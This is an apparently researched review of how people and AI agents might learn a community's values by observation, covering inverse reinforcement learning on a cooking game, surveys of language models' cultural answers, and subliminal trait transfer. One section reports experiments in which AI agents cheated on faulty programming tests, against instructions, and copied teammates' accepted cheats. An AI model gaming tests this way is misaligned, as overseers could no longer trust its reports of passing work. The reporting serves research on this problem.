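Rules about how to punish also differ between human societies, so people presumably have to learn them. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* describes a method for testing whether people can learn them by watching others punish. The crucial test is whether they apply what they have seen to offences they haven't seen punished. To do that, they have to work out what the punished acts had in common. Someone who sees a child scolded for taking a biscuit could conclude that the offence was stealing, eating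 before dinner or making a mess.

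## Agents trained on the play of two cultural groups

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, trained agents on the behaviour of real people, whereas the agents in those simulations learned from programs or from one another. They recorded White and Latino adults in the United States playing a cooking game and inferred a reward function from each group's play. They then tested whether an agent with a group's reward function would be about as generous as that group, first in the same game and later in a task about money. This is the most direct test to date of whether a machine could learn a culture's values by observation.

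### A kitchen with an unfair layout

The game was a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen. A chef earns 10 points by putting three onions in a pot, pouring the cooked soup into a bowl and delivering it. The chef on the right has to walk much further to fetch onions. The chef on the left can help by leaving an onion on the "cooperation bridge", a counter between the two halves, but this takes time they could have spent making another soup.

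Each participant played three 60-second rounds. In the first and third rounds, they played on the easier left side. Whenever the chef on the right walked past the bridge empty-handed, it asked for help by making an exclamation mark appear there. In the second round, participants played on the right. For a random half, the other chef left onions on the bridge, and for the rest it never did. Participants didn't know that the other chef was a computer program.

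The researchers recruited 190 adults who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to share more because earlier research had described Latinos in the US as more collectivist, meaning that they tend to put more weight on the group's welfare. According to the University of Washington, the team also drew on earlier work there that found 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more prone to altruism than other children.

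### What the players did

| | White participants | Latino participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 190 | 110 |
| Onions shared per soup delivered, first round | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Standard deviation | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Women | 77.9% | 51.8% |
| Politically left-leaning | 42.6% | 54.6% |

In the first round, Latino participants shared more onions on average, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. But in each group, the standard deviation was larger than the average. Since nobody can share fewer than zero onions, many people must have shared little or nothing while a few shared a great deal. Group membership would explain only about 4% of the variation in sharing.

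Participants who received help in the second round shared about twice as many onions per soup in the third round as in the first, while those who received no help hardly changed. A minute of help from a stranger increased sharing by about as much as the two cultural groups differed.

Latino participants still tended to share more after the first round, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, so this study's evidence for a cultural difference comes from 60 seconds of play per person. The difference may have persisted in later play but been obscured, since half the participants had just received help.

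### Turning play into a reward function

The agents learned only from the first round. The researchers cut the recordings into 2,958 short traces. Each trace starts when a player picks up an onion and ends when the player puts it on the bridge or in their own pot, so the agents learned about a single decision, whether to give the onion away or keep it. In 476 traces, about one in six, the player gave it away.

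The reward function took in 18 numbers describing each moment of the game. Six gave the agent's position relative to the onions, the stove and the bridge, and four gave the direction it was facing. Another four tracked its progress along the shortest path to the stove with an onion. The last four recorded whether the agent had an onion, whether the other chef had one, whether one was on the bridge, and whether any were in the pot.

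To find the rewards, Oliveira and colleagues used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the learner needs some way to choose between them. In its simplest form, this method applies the softmax formula to whole paths instead of single actions:

P(path) ∝ exp(total reward along the path)

Entropy is a measure of randomness. The method picks the most random way of behaving that matches what people did on average, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond the data.

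The learning goes round in a loop:

1. Start with an arbitrary reward function.
2. Train an agent by reinforcement learning to earn as much of that reward as it can.
3. Count how often the agent visits each situation, and compare this with how often people did.
4. Raise the reward for situations the agent visits too rarely, lower it for those it visits too often, and go back to step 2.

In symbols, the direction of each correction is

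change in reward for situation s ∝ people's visits to s − agent's visits to s

When the agent visits every situation as often as people did, the corrections are zero and learning stops.

Suppose there are only two paths, sharing an onion and keeping it, and people share 16% of the time. If both paths start with a reward of 0, the agent shares half the time. That is 34 percentage points more often than people do, so the learner lowers the reward for sharing to −0.34 and raises the reward for keeping to 0.34. The agent then shares 34% of the time, and 26% after another correction. The rewards settle when sharing is worth about 1.65 less than keeping, because exp(−1.65) / (1 + exp(−1.65)) is about 0.16.

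In this simple case, the difference in reward contains exactly the same information as the sharing rate. If one group shared 10% of its onions and another 20%, the learner would assign sharing a reward 2.20 lower than keeping for the first group and 1.39 lower for the second. The reward function becomes more useful than the percentage only when the agent faces a situation that the players didn't face.

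The researchers used a small neural network as the reward function and trained it separately on four sets of traces. One set contained the play of the Latino participants, and another contained that of the White participants. For comparison, a third set contained only traces in which someone gave an onion away, which produced a fully altruistic agent, and a fourth contained only traces in which someone kept it, which produced a non-altruistic agent.

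The reward functions for both cultural groups assigned a high value to having onions in the pot, which makes sense because the goal was to cook soup. The function trained on Latino participants assigned a higher value to an onion on the bridge and to an onion in the other chef's hands.

### Sharing in new kitchens

To compare the agents, Oliveira and colleagues calculated a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward along a sharing path / average reward along a cooking path

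The researchers rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, then divided the average reward for steps towards the bridge by the average for steps towards the stove. If these averages are 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the ratio is 0.5. The non-altruistic agent had the lowest ratio, followed in increasing order by the agents trained on White participants' play, on Latino participants' play and on altruistic traces. Even the non-altruistic agent's ratio was above zero, because some of the things it gets reward for, such as holding an onion, occur on both paths.

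The ratio measures how attractive the reward function makes each path, not how many onions an agent gives away, so it can't be compared directly with the players' 0.14 and 0.24. The order of the four agents shows that the method detected which group shared more, but it doesn't show that each agent shared as much as its group.

The researchers then moved the players, onions and counters to create six new kitchens, and used the same reward functions without further training. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three kitchens, more in two, and about the same in one. The agent trained on Latino participants had the higher sharing ratio in all six. Both agents had relatively high ratios where helping took fewer steps, much as people help more readily when it takes less effort.

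All six tests used the same two reward functions, so they aren't six separate confirmations of a cultural difference. If the original estimates were off by chance, the results in every kitchen could be off in the same direction. The researchers also had no recordings of people in the new kitchens, so they couldn't check whether Latino and White players would differ there as the agents did.

### From onions to money

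The most ambitious test replaced the kitchen with a task about giving away money. The agent and a poorer agent each have some money, and at every step each pays expenses of 1 unit, or sometimes 2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, and the poorer agent receives 2. At each step, the agent can keep its money or give 1 unit away.

The agent's reward at each step has three parts:

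reward = 1 if it has money + w if the other agent has money − 1 if its own balance falls to 0

The number w, which came from the cooking game, was 0.08 for the agent trained on White participants and 0.27 for the one trained on Latino participants. The non-altruistic agent had a w of 0, and the fully altruistic agent had a w of 1.

The agent's salary averages 1.25 units a step and its expenses average 1.2, so it can just about support itself. The poorer agent receives only 0.25 units a step towards the same expenses and would soon run out without gifts. One unit pays for about one step of either agent's expenses. A step at zero costs the agent 2, because it loses the reward of 1 for having money and also pays the penalty of 1. As a rough guide, giving is worthwhile when

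2 × P(the agent will later run short for lack of that unit) < w

An agent with a w of 0.08 should give only if this probability is below 4%, while one with a w of 0.27 should give whenever it is below about 13%.

The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often than the other agent, and both tended to donate when they had plenty and the other player had run out. The agent trained on Latino participants still donated more often when the researchers doubled the length of the task or changed the odds of a large expense.

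But once the two agents had these values of w, the one with the larger w was almost certain to give more. The task does show that a number learned in one setting can guide sensible decisions in another, but there are several reasons to doubt that it is the right number for the new setting.

Oliveira and colleagues connected onions to money by hand. They treated "other agent has onion" as "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" as "I have the resource". The second choice isn't obvious, since the 18 numbers also included whether the agent was holding an onion, which seems closer to having money. A different choice could have produced a different w. The researchers acknowledge that they made this connection themselves and that hand-made features can introduce bias. They say that learning features that carry over between tasks is an important direction for future research.

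It is also unclear how well w measures generosity even in the kitchen. Each trace ends when the player puts the onion down, before the other chef can pick it up. The value of seeing the other chef with an onion may therefore partly reflect onions that chef had fetched for itself or received earlier.

The researchers trained one reward function per group and reported no margin of error for 0.08 or 0.27. The second number is more than three times the first, although Latino participants shared only 1.7 times as many onions per soup. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the two scales needn't match. Retraining on random halves of each group would show how much the numbers depend on which players were in the sample.

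Finally, no people played the donation task. If Latino and White participants gave equally in it, what the agents learned about onions would not apply to money. Oliveira and colleagues make this point and say that such a result would mean the AI was culturally misaligned. They cite a study by Cronk in which Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the researcher presented it in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving. Which value applied seems to have depended on the kind of exchange the men thought they were taking part in.

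### How much of the difference was cultural

The two groups differed in gender balance as well as culture. Women made up 77.9% of the White participants but 51.8% of the Latino participants, and men shared more than women. The researchers put the gender difference at about 10%, twice the cultural difference. If this means that men shared 0.1 to 0.2 more onions per soup, the larger proportion of men among the Latino participants would account for 0.03 to 0.05 of the 0.10 gap between the groups.

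Oliveira and colleagues report that Latino participants still shared significantly more when gender, age and political orientation were controlled for, so the higher proportion of men among them does not fully explain the difference. But the agents learned from each group's traces without this adjustment, so the agent trained on Latino participants probably learned some of its generosity from the extra men. Training on groups with the same proportions of men and women would have avoided this.

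The measure of sharing also depends partly on skill. A player who gives away one onion scores 0.5 if they deliver two soups, but 0.2 if they deliver five. A group with less practice at video games could look more generous for that reason alone.

Participants received a flat payment of about $2 for ten minutes, whatever they scored, so giving away an onion lost them only a few seconds and perhaps some points. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the low stakes may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, and that the difference might change if players earned money for each soup. As with the boy who gave up nothing to help, sharing that requires so little sacrifice is weak evidence of how much someone cares.

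The players may also have had other reasons for sharing. The other chef kept asking for onions, and the game had a special counter for passing them, so some players may have thought that sharing was part of the task. Others may have been curious about what would happen. The researchers list as a limitation that they didn't ask participants about their beliefs or intentions. Their method would assign the same reward to an onion on the bridge, whatever the player's motive.

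Even if the difference was cultural, each agent learned a group average that may describe few of the group's members. Suppose four people in five share nothing and the fifth shares one onion with every soup. The average is 0.2 onions per soup, but an agent that shared at that rate would not behave like any of them. It would also not learn whether the group approves of the person who shares or thinks she is foolish, which matters to a newcomer.

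### Why learn rewards instead of copying

Oliveira and colleagues accept that a simpler program that imitated each group directly would also have produced an agent with the group's average behaviour in the original kitchen. They argue for learning rewards instead because a reward attached to a feature, such as the other chef having an onion, still applies when that feature appears somewhere new. People can also inspect the rewards. For example, a designer could check from time to time how much the agent values the other chef having an onion, and investigate if that value changed.

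The argument about new situations is reasonable, and the four-legged robot that learned to crawl after losing the use of two legs supports it. But the study didn't include an imitating agent, so it can't show how much better the reward-learning agents did in the new kitchens than an imitator would have. An imitator with the same 18 inputs might have done fairly well, because those inputs describe the agent's position relative to the stove and the bridge, wherever they are. The donation task would be harder for an imitator, since it would have learned only how to move around a kitchen.

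The argument about inspection depends on people being able to understand the inputs. "Other agent has onion" is easy to understand because the researchers chose it. A program that learned its own features from video might require researchers to make fewer choices by hand, but its rewards would be harder for people to read. Oliveira and colleagues recognise this conflict and hope that methods for explaining neural networks will ease it.

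In this kitchen, both chefs want onions, so an agent can help without working out what the other chef prefers. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses another kitchen based on Overcooked, with three chefs who work in pairs, where an agent has to distinguish what each chef wants for itself from how much it cares about its partner. The method estimates the two separately, so an AI partner can treat a chef with any chosen degree of altruism, from hostile to generous, even if it has seen only antisocial behaviour. With a rival method, the chefs did no better as the AI partner was set to be more altruistic, and sometimes did worse.

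Rajesh Rao, the senior researcher, told the University of Washington that he expects the approach to scale up with more data from more cultures, and that a company could use it to adapt a model to a culture before deploying the model there. The study, however, presents the results as a proof of concept and leaves open how much data an agent would need to learn a new group's values, and whether it would also need new features. It also notes that an agent could pick up a group's prejudices along with its generosity, and suggests filtering what the agent learns and does.

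### Values inferred from answers to dilemmas

The Moral Machine, an earlier project, drew on far more people but used their answers to hypothetical questions. Its website asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In each scenario, the car can stay on course or swerve, and the choice determines which people or animals die. By October 2017, the site had collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries.

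*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, by Richard Kim and colleagues, applied the hierarchical approach of Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum to these answers. It describes the characters by features such as being young, elderly or a doctor, and gives each respondent a weight for every feature. The value of an outcome is the sum of the weights of those it saves. With only two options, the softmax formula becomes

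P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U))

where U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying. Suppose someone gives a child a weight of 1 and an elderly person a weight of 0.4. If swerving saves two children and staying saves three elderly people, U is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, and she chooses to swerve with a probability of 0.69.

Kim and colleagues call the average of a group's weights the group norm. Unlike the 2017 model, theirs also learns which weights tend to go together. For example, a culture that values infants highly probably also values pregnant women highly, so the model can estimate one weight from the other. As an illustration, they inferred a group norm for Denmark, along with individual weights, from 1,287 answers by 99 people.

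The test of the model used data from 10,000 respondents who had each judged 13 scenarios. The model learned from the first eight answers of a sample of these people and predicted the other five. Its predictions improved as the sample grew from 4 people to 128, but those of a version that treated each person separately didn't. The full model also did better than versions that gave everyone the same weights.

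An agent trained this way could have kept the individual differences that were averaged out in the kitchen game. But the researchers drew respondents at random from the whole website and treated each sample as a single group, so the prediction test didn't show whether knowing someone's country or community helps to predict their answers.

Response times also indirectly supported the model. People took longer on average to answer when the model predicted that they were nearly as likely to swerve as to stay, which suggests that it had identified which dilemmas people found difficult. Kim and colleagues propose using response times as extra evidence in future, because a quick answer may mean that someone strongly prefers one outcome.

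Respondents had nothing at stake when they answered, and hardly any of them will ever face such a choice. What people say about a dilemma may differ from what they would do, as it did for the children who said they should share stickers equally and then kept most of them. The kitchen game at least recorded what people did, though the stakes were very low.

### Learning what a value means in each setting

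The donation task involved only money, so the researchers had to decide themselves what would correspond to generosity with onions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues offer a way to learn this kind of connection. Their 2026 method for inferring an agent's values first learns what each value means in a particular setting, and then how much weight each agent gives it.

Their example is a driver choosing between two routes. The city route is quicker but uses more fuel. It scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the motorway, although she cares more about efficiency, because it saves a lot of fuel and is only slightly slower. An observer who assumed that she always acts on her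 most important value would wrongly conclude that she cares more about sustainability.

In the first stage, experts compare pairs of action sequences and judge how much better one serves a given value. The target for each comparison is

y = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

where A and B are the scores of the two sequences. For the efficiency of the two routes, y is 0.57, slightly in favour of the city. A neural network learns scores that reproduce these judgments. The researchers use comparisons because behaviour alone reveals too little at this stage. If someone always chooses the first of three options, an observer can't tell which of the other two she would prefer.

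The second stage uses maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the weights from an agent's observed behaviour. This is easier than the kitchen problem because the learner has to estimate only one number for each value.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In one, a firefighter balances professionalism (such as preparing equipment before going in) against proximity (saving as many people as possible, even in great danger). In the other, drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

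| Simulation | True weights | Weights the method found |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter (professionalism, proximity) | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Driver who cares most about efficiency (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 |
| Driver who cares most about sustainability (same order) | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 |

The method recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. The drivers' weights were sometimes well off, although the learned policy chose the same routes as the real drivers, apart from ties. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so drivers with quite different priorities take the same roads. The method assigned some weight to sustainability for the first driver, who didn't care about it at all. This error would show only if someone built a fast road that wasted fuel.

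An agent couldn't tell whether a community values kindness or obedience more until it saw the two conflict, such as when someone is ordered to do something unkind.

The simulations were also easier than real life. The method had direct access to each simulated agent's policy, so it didn't have to estimate behaviour from a limited number of examples. The agents acted only on their values, except to settle ties, while a real driver's choices may also depend on being late or lost. In the first stage, the method used 10,000 comparisons for the firefighter and 7,000 for the drivers, which would be a lot of work for human experts.

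In principle, this method could replace the step from onions to money that Oliveira and colleagues made by hand. People would compare pairs of episodes in the kitchen for generosity, and then pairs from the donation task. The agent would learn what generosity looks like in each, and could carry over the weight a group gives it. But the 2026 study used different values in its two simulations, so it didn't test whether a weight learned in one setting predicts behaviour in another, and the Maasai example suggests that such a weight sometimes won't.

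### Finding groups in the data

Oliveira and colleagues grouped people by how they identified themselves. An agent could instead group people by how they rank values. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) describe a method for this in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. The method learns a single meaning of each value for the whole society, clusters people who give the values similar weights, and trains a separate policy for each cluster.

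The researchers judge the clusters by two measures. Representativeness is how often a cluster's value system agrees with its members' own preferences, averaged over everyone. Conciseness is how often the two most similar clusters disagree. One cluster for each person would give perfect representativeness, but if two people had the same preferences, conciseness would be zero. A good solution uses only as many clusters as it needs to represent people well. Such a solution could show, for instance, that the few generous players in both halves of the kitchen study had more in common with each other than with the rest of their own ethnic groups.

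These methods assume that people nearly agree on what each value means, even if they weight the values differently. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), which introduced the approach for simpler choices, acknowledges that this may not hold in multicultural societies. If two communities understood fairness differently, these methods could wrongly represent this as a difference in how much weight they give it.

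A cluster also may not correspond to a culture. When the 2025 study grouped people by their stated travel preferences, the groups partly reflected the purpose of their trips, such as shopping or business. A learner that treated such groups as cultures might conclude that a person had changed cultures when only the purpose of her trip had changed.

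## What language models take from human text and from one another

Oliveira and colleagues knew exactly which minutes of play their agents learned from. A language model learns from far more material, much of it hard to trace. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) write in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that tens of thousands of people supply these ratings.

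A model trained on text learns about sharing from what people wrote about it, which is closer to testimony than to watching a mother share sweets. Researchers also usually study a model after its training is over, rather than training copies of it in different cultures and comparing them. So when a model answers as an Egyptian would, they can't tell whether this comes from Egyptian newspapers, foreign books about Egypt, published survey results or the people who rated its answers.

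### Matching a country's survey answers

Many of these studies use the World Values Survey, which asks people about religion, family, work and politics. Its 2017–2022 wave covered 93,728 people in 64 countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 of the survey's questions, using 13 pairings of a language with a country, such as Arabic with Egypt. They asked each question in four ways: in the local language without naming a country, with a statement that the user came from the country, with an instruction to answer as if the model came from there, and with a request to predict how someone from there would answer.

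The researchers measured the gap between the model's answer and local people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. They then calculated how much each wording reduced the gap, compared with asking in English without naming a country:

improvement = gap for the plain English question − gap for the new wording

| Model | Local language only | User's country named | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
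| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translating the question made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude. Naming the country helped Claude about equally in all three wordings. Even so, asking GPT-5.4 for predictions reduced its original gap of 0.343 by only about a fifth.

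The model couldn't have closed the gap completely, because it had to choose one answer while people in the same country disagree. If 62% of people in a country answer yes to a question, a model that answers yes still has a gap of 0.38. The scores are therefore better for comparing wordings than for judging how well a model has learned about a country.

The models improved most on questions about religion and much less on questions about democracy and trust in institutions. They also improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, where Wedgwood and colleagues think smaller and more selective adjustments were needed. We would expect roughly this pattern from an observer who had learned the well-known contrasts between countries but not the finer differences.

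In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested whether models can also estimate how a country's values have changed. They tested GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries with at least three rounds of survey data between about 1999 and 2023. For each of ten questions, the models estimated what share of a country's population would choose each answer, so the estimates could reflect disagreement within the country. The researchers then placed the estimates and the real answers on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a focus on economic and physical security to a focus on tolerance and self-expression.

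The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions, but several years behind. They captured only part of the actual change, added change where there had been little, and rarely reproduced a reversal. The finding about reversals rests on few cases, because at most seven of the 40 countries had clearly reversed direction.

The lag may arise because text preserves the opinions of people who have since changed their minds or died, whereas a child learns mostly from people who are alive now. Learning from behaviour was supposed to let a machine keep up as a community's values change, and a model trained on old text loses some of that advantage.

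### What an answer shows about action

A model's survey answer shows that it can produce a group's typical answer to a question worded in a particular way. That takes knowledge of the group, like the knowledge Kelly's scholar has of Sparta. A model that predicts Egyptian answers in one conversation and Mexican answers in the next hasn't adopted both sets of values.

The model's answer to the plain question may be closer to a view of its own. But that answer also changed when a user asked the question in another language or mentioned their country.

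These answers have no consequences for the model, and it could act differently from what it says, as the younger children did in the sticker study. The people who answered the World Values Survey may not always live by their answers either, so a model that matched those answers perfectly would match only what people say. To find out how a model acts, researchers have to give it a task and a reason to act against the values it has stated.

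### The morals of 14 stories

Researchers can study values less directly by asking people what a story teaches. One reader of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that those who have food should share it. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language, into all 14 languages. Three people from the matching region then wrote a moral for each of the 196 texts, making 588 morals in all.

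Seven models also wrote morals and were told to answer as a native speaker from the country concerned. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are older than most of the models in the survey studies, were the most successful. The researchers compared the morals with programs that turn a sentence's meaning into a list of numbers.

On average, a reader's moral was closer to those GPT-4o and Gemini gave than to another reader's, even when both readers spoke the same language. A model can achieve this by giving an answer that falls between the readers' own. If two readers' morals were at 0 and 10 on a line, they would be 10 apart, but a moral at 5 would be 5 from each. Wu and Piper give much the same explanation.

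These two models' morals also varied less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the idea of justice in 12 of the 14 languages. Wu and Piper describe this as cultural flattening, but their results for human readers suggest that cultural differences were a small part of the variety the models missed. Morals by readers with different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. The average was only 0.011 higher for readers who shared a language, a difference that could be chance. Nearly all the variety came from differences between individuals, which are missing when a single model writes every moral, however much it has learned about cultures.

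The researchers also sorted the morals by which of ten basic values they expressed. The models favoured common values such as security and benevolence, and under-represented rarer ones such as power and hedonism. Someone who learned a village's values from these morals might not realise that anyone there wanted power.

When GPT-4o sorted the morals, 36% of the human morals expressed none of the ten values, compared with 3% of the models' morals. When Gemini sorted them, the figures were 5% and 0.1%. In both cases the models' morals were more likely to express at least one of the values, but the results differ too much to say how much more likely.

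In a separate survey, readers preferred morals written by GPT-4o to those written by people. Readers' preference is therefore a poor test of whether a model has captured what a community thinks.

### Passing on culture or learning it

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that language models pass on culture without learning about the world as children do. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compares the models to writing, print and libraries, which give people access to what others have worked out. Children learn from others, but they also act on the world and revise their ideas when something unexpected happens.

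On this account, children also imitate differently from language models. Children consider what a person is trying to do and leave out mistakes and failed attempts, as Meltzoff's toddlers did with the dumbbell. A model's imitation can be described as mapping one pattern onto another. Yiu and colleagues leave open whether models might also imitate as children do.

They supported their case with an experiment in which children and models had to choose a substitute for a missing tool. For example, someone without a compass can draw a circle more easily with a round-bottomed teapot than with a ruler. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time, while GPT-4, the best of the models, did so 76% of the time. Those models are long out of date, so Gopnik's case now depends more on how models learn than on these scores.

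Farrell and colleagues extend the argument to values, saying that people can create new values and pass them on, while cultural technologies transmit and organise existing ones. They liken chatbots to Anansi, the trickster of folk tales, whom listeners treat as an agent although they know he isn't real. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind. By that definition, a model could help to spread generosity without being generous, just as a library can. Gopnik was still contrasting children with AI in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (The Humanist Review, July 2026).

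The best reply starts from the fact that people with beliefs and desires wrote most of the text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that the text so far constrains what its author could believe, want and intend. Suppose a letter begins, "I ate the whole loaf before my brother came home, and". The next words are more likely to express shame if the writer values sharing. An ideal predictor would consider every kind of author who might have written the letter:

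P(next words | text so far) = Σ P(next words | author, text so far) × P(author | text so far)

The last term is a guess about the author's beliefs and desires, based on what the author has written. This is inverse planning applied to words instead of movements. Training a model to predict text could therefore teach it to infer what people value, although the formula doesn't show that any real model does so. The same paper accepts that a model starts out not committed to any particular beliefs, so the reply defends the claim that models infer values, but not that they adopt them.

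Models can also use information from others selectively. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave groups of five identical agents a message board and didn't tell them to use it. Agents that learned from each other posted more when their tasks overlapped, and least when learning alone was easiest. Theories of human social learning predict both patterns. This selectivity distinguishes the agents from a library, but they were exchanging facts about their tasks, so the study provides little evidence about how models learn values.

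*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026), which shares an author with the 2025 article, argues that a model can be both a technology and a participant. It still calls AI systems a cultural and social technology, but it also describes a model as "a new actor" that rewrites the culture it is used to study.

Part of the dispute is about what "observing" means. If reading what people wrote counts as observing them, training on text is social learning in the broad sense. Whether the model ends up with values of its own is a separate question. The ratings are a more likely source of such values than the text, because training on them rewards some kinds of answer over others, much as the simulated caregiver rewarded her learner for moving boulders. But any such values would come from the raters and the company instructing them, who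 may not share the values of the communities that wrote the text.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers can also train one model on text that another model produced. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this training can pass a trait from one model to the other even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes said cats. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

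*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and confirmed the general finding, though the size of the effect differed for some animals. The other 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. If that is right, the effect may not occur with other training methods. OpenAI doesn't publish details of how its service trains models, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the GPT results.

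Nobody could tell from a list of numbers that its author preferred cats. Two models can therefore come to share a preference without either inferring the other's goals, as the agents in the maze came to share an expert's values. This is another reason not to treat similar answers as evidence of goal inference. The preference lasted beyond a single conversation because training had changed the second model.

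### How cheating spread among agents

Agents can also influence each other while they work, without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass it. An honest agent could submit code that failed the test or report the fault.

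When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' earlier work and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In these teams, Vaid didn't control who saw a cheat, so part of the difference could be because some problems were easier to cheat on. Other experiments avoided this by planting the cheat. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

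The 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, although neither group had seen an example of cheating. Most of the difference seems to come from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Many agents therefore cheated without having seen an example, after only a hint about what would count as success.

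Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours without labels. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a different problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

### Why spread is weaker evidence than adoption

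A behaviour can spread through a group without anyone coming to value it. Commuters who see others walk through a broken ticket gate may follow them without caring any less about honesty. Vaid suggests two ways this could have happened among the agents. They may have taken the acceptance as permission, or they may have learned a working method from a teammate's code.

When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, as one would expect if agents were relying on permission. But most still copied it, which suggests that having a method also mattered.

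Vaid then gave agents a new problem without showing them any teammates' work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

What this shows depends on whether the learner is the agent in one conversation or the model itself. The agent's behaviour did carry over to a new problem, though the accepted cheat was still there earlier in the conversation. The model learned nothing lasting, because its weights, the numbers set in training, did not change. The weights did change in the experiment with the lists of numbers, but a favourite animal is very different from a value that guides choices even when that means giving something up.

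Different tests could distinguish between these explanations. An agent that has only picked up a method should stop cheating when the method no longer works, and one that relies on permission should stop when someone clearly withdraws it. An agent that has come to value passing more than following the rules would look for new ways to cheat in unfamiliar kinds of work, even if it could see no accepted cheat and would be penalized for cheating. Vaid used only programming problems with a faulty test, and leaves open whether including an accepted cheat in a model's training data would have a lasting effect.

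Researchers could study generosity in a similar way by training two copies of one model, each on records of how a different community shares, leaving out any statement of the rules. They could then give both copies an unfamiliar task in which sharing carries a penalty. If the copies differed in the same way as the communities, the records would be the likely cause, because the copies would otherwise be identical.

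## What a model of acquiring shared values must include

If two copies of a model observed different communities and learned to share in different ways, researchers would still have to find out what each copy had learned. It might be a value, a rule people follow to avoid gossip, or a habit that makes sense only when food is plentiful. Research on aligning AI with human values often doesn't address this question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from the field. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute for them, and 91% didn't say whose values they meant.

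To acquire a community's values by observation, a learner would need to:

1. separate what people value from the norms they follow, their abilities and their circumstances;
2. represent differences within a group, and people who belong to several groups;
3. learn concepts that apply in more than one task;
4. choose whom to learn from;
5. have a rule for when a value it has inferred becomes its own;
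6. follow change, including change that AI causes.

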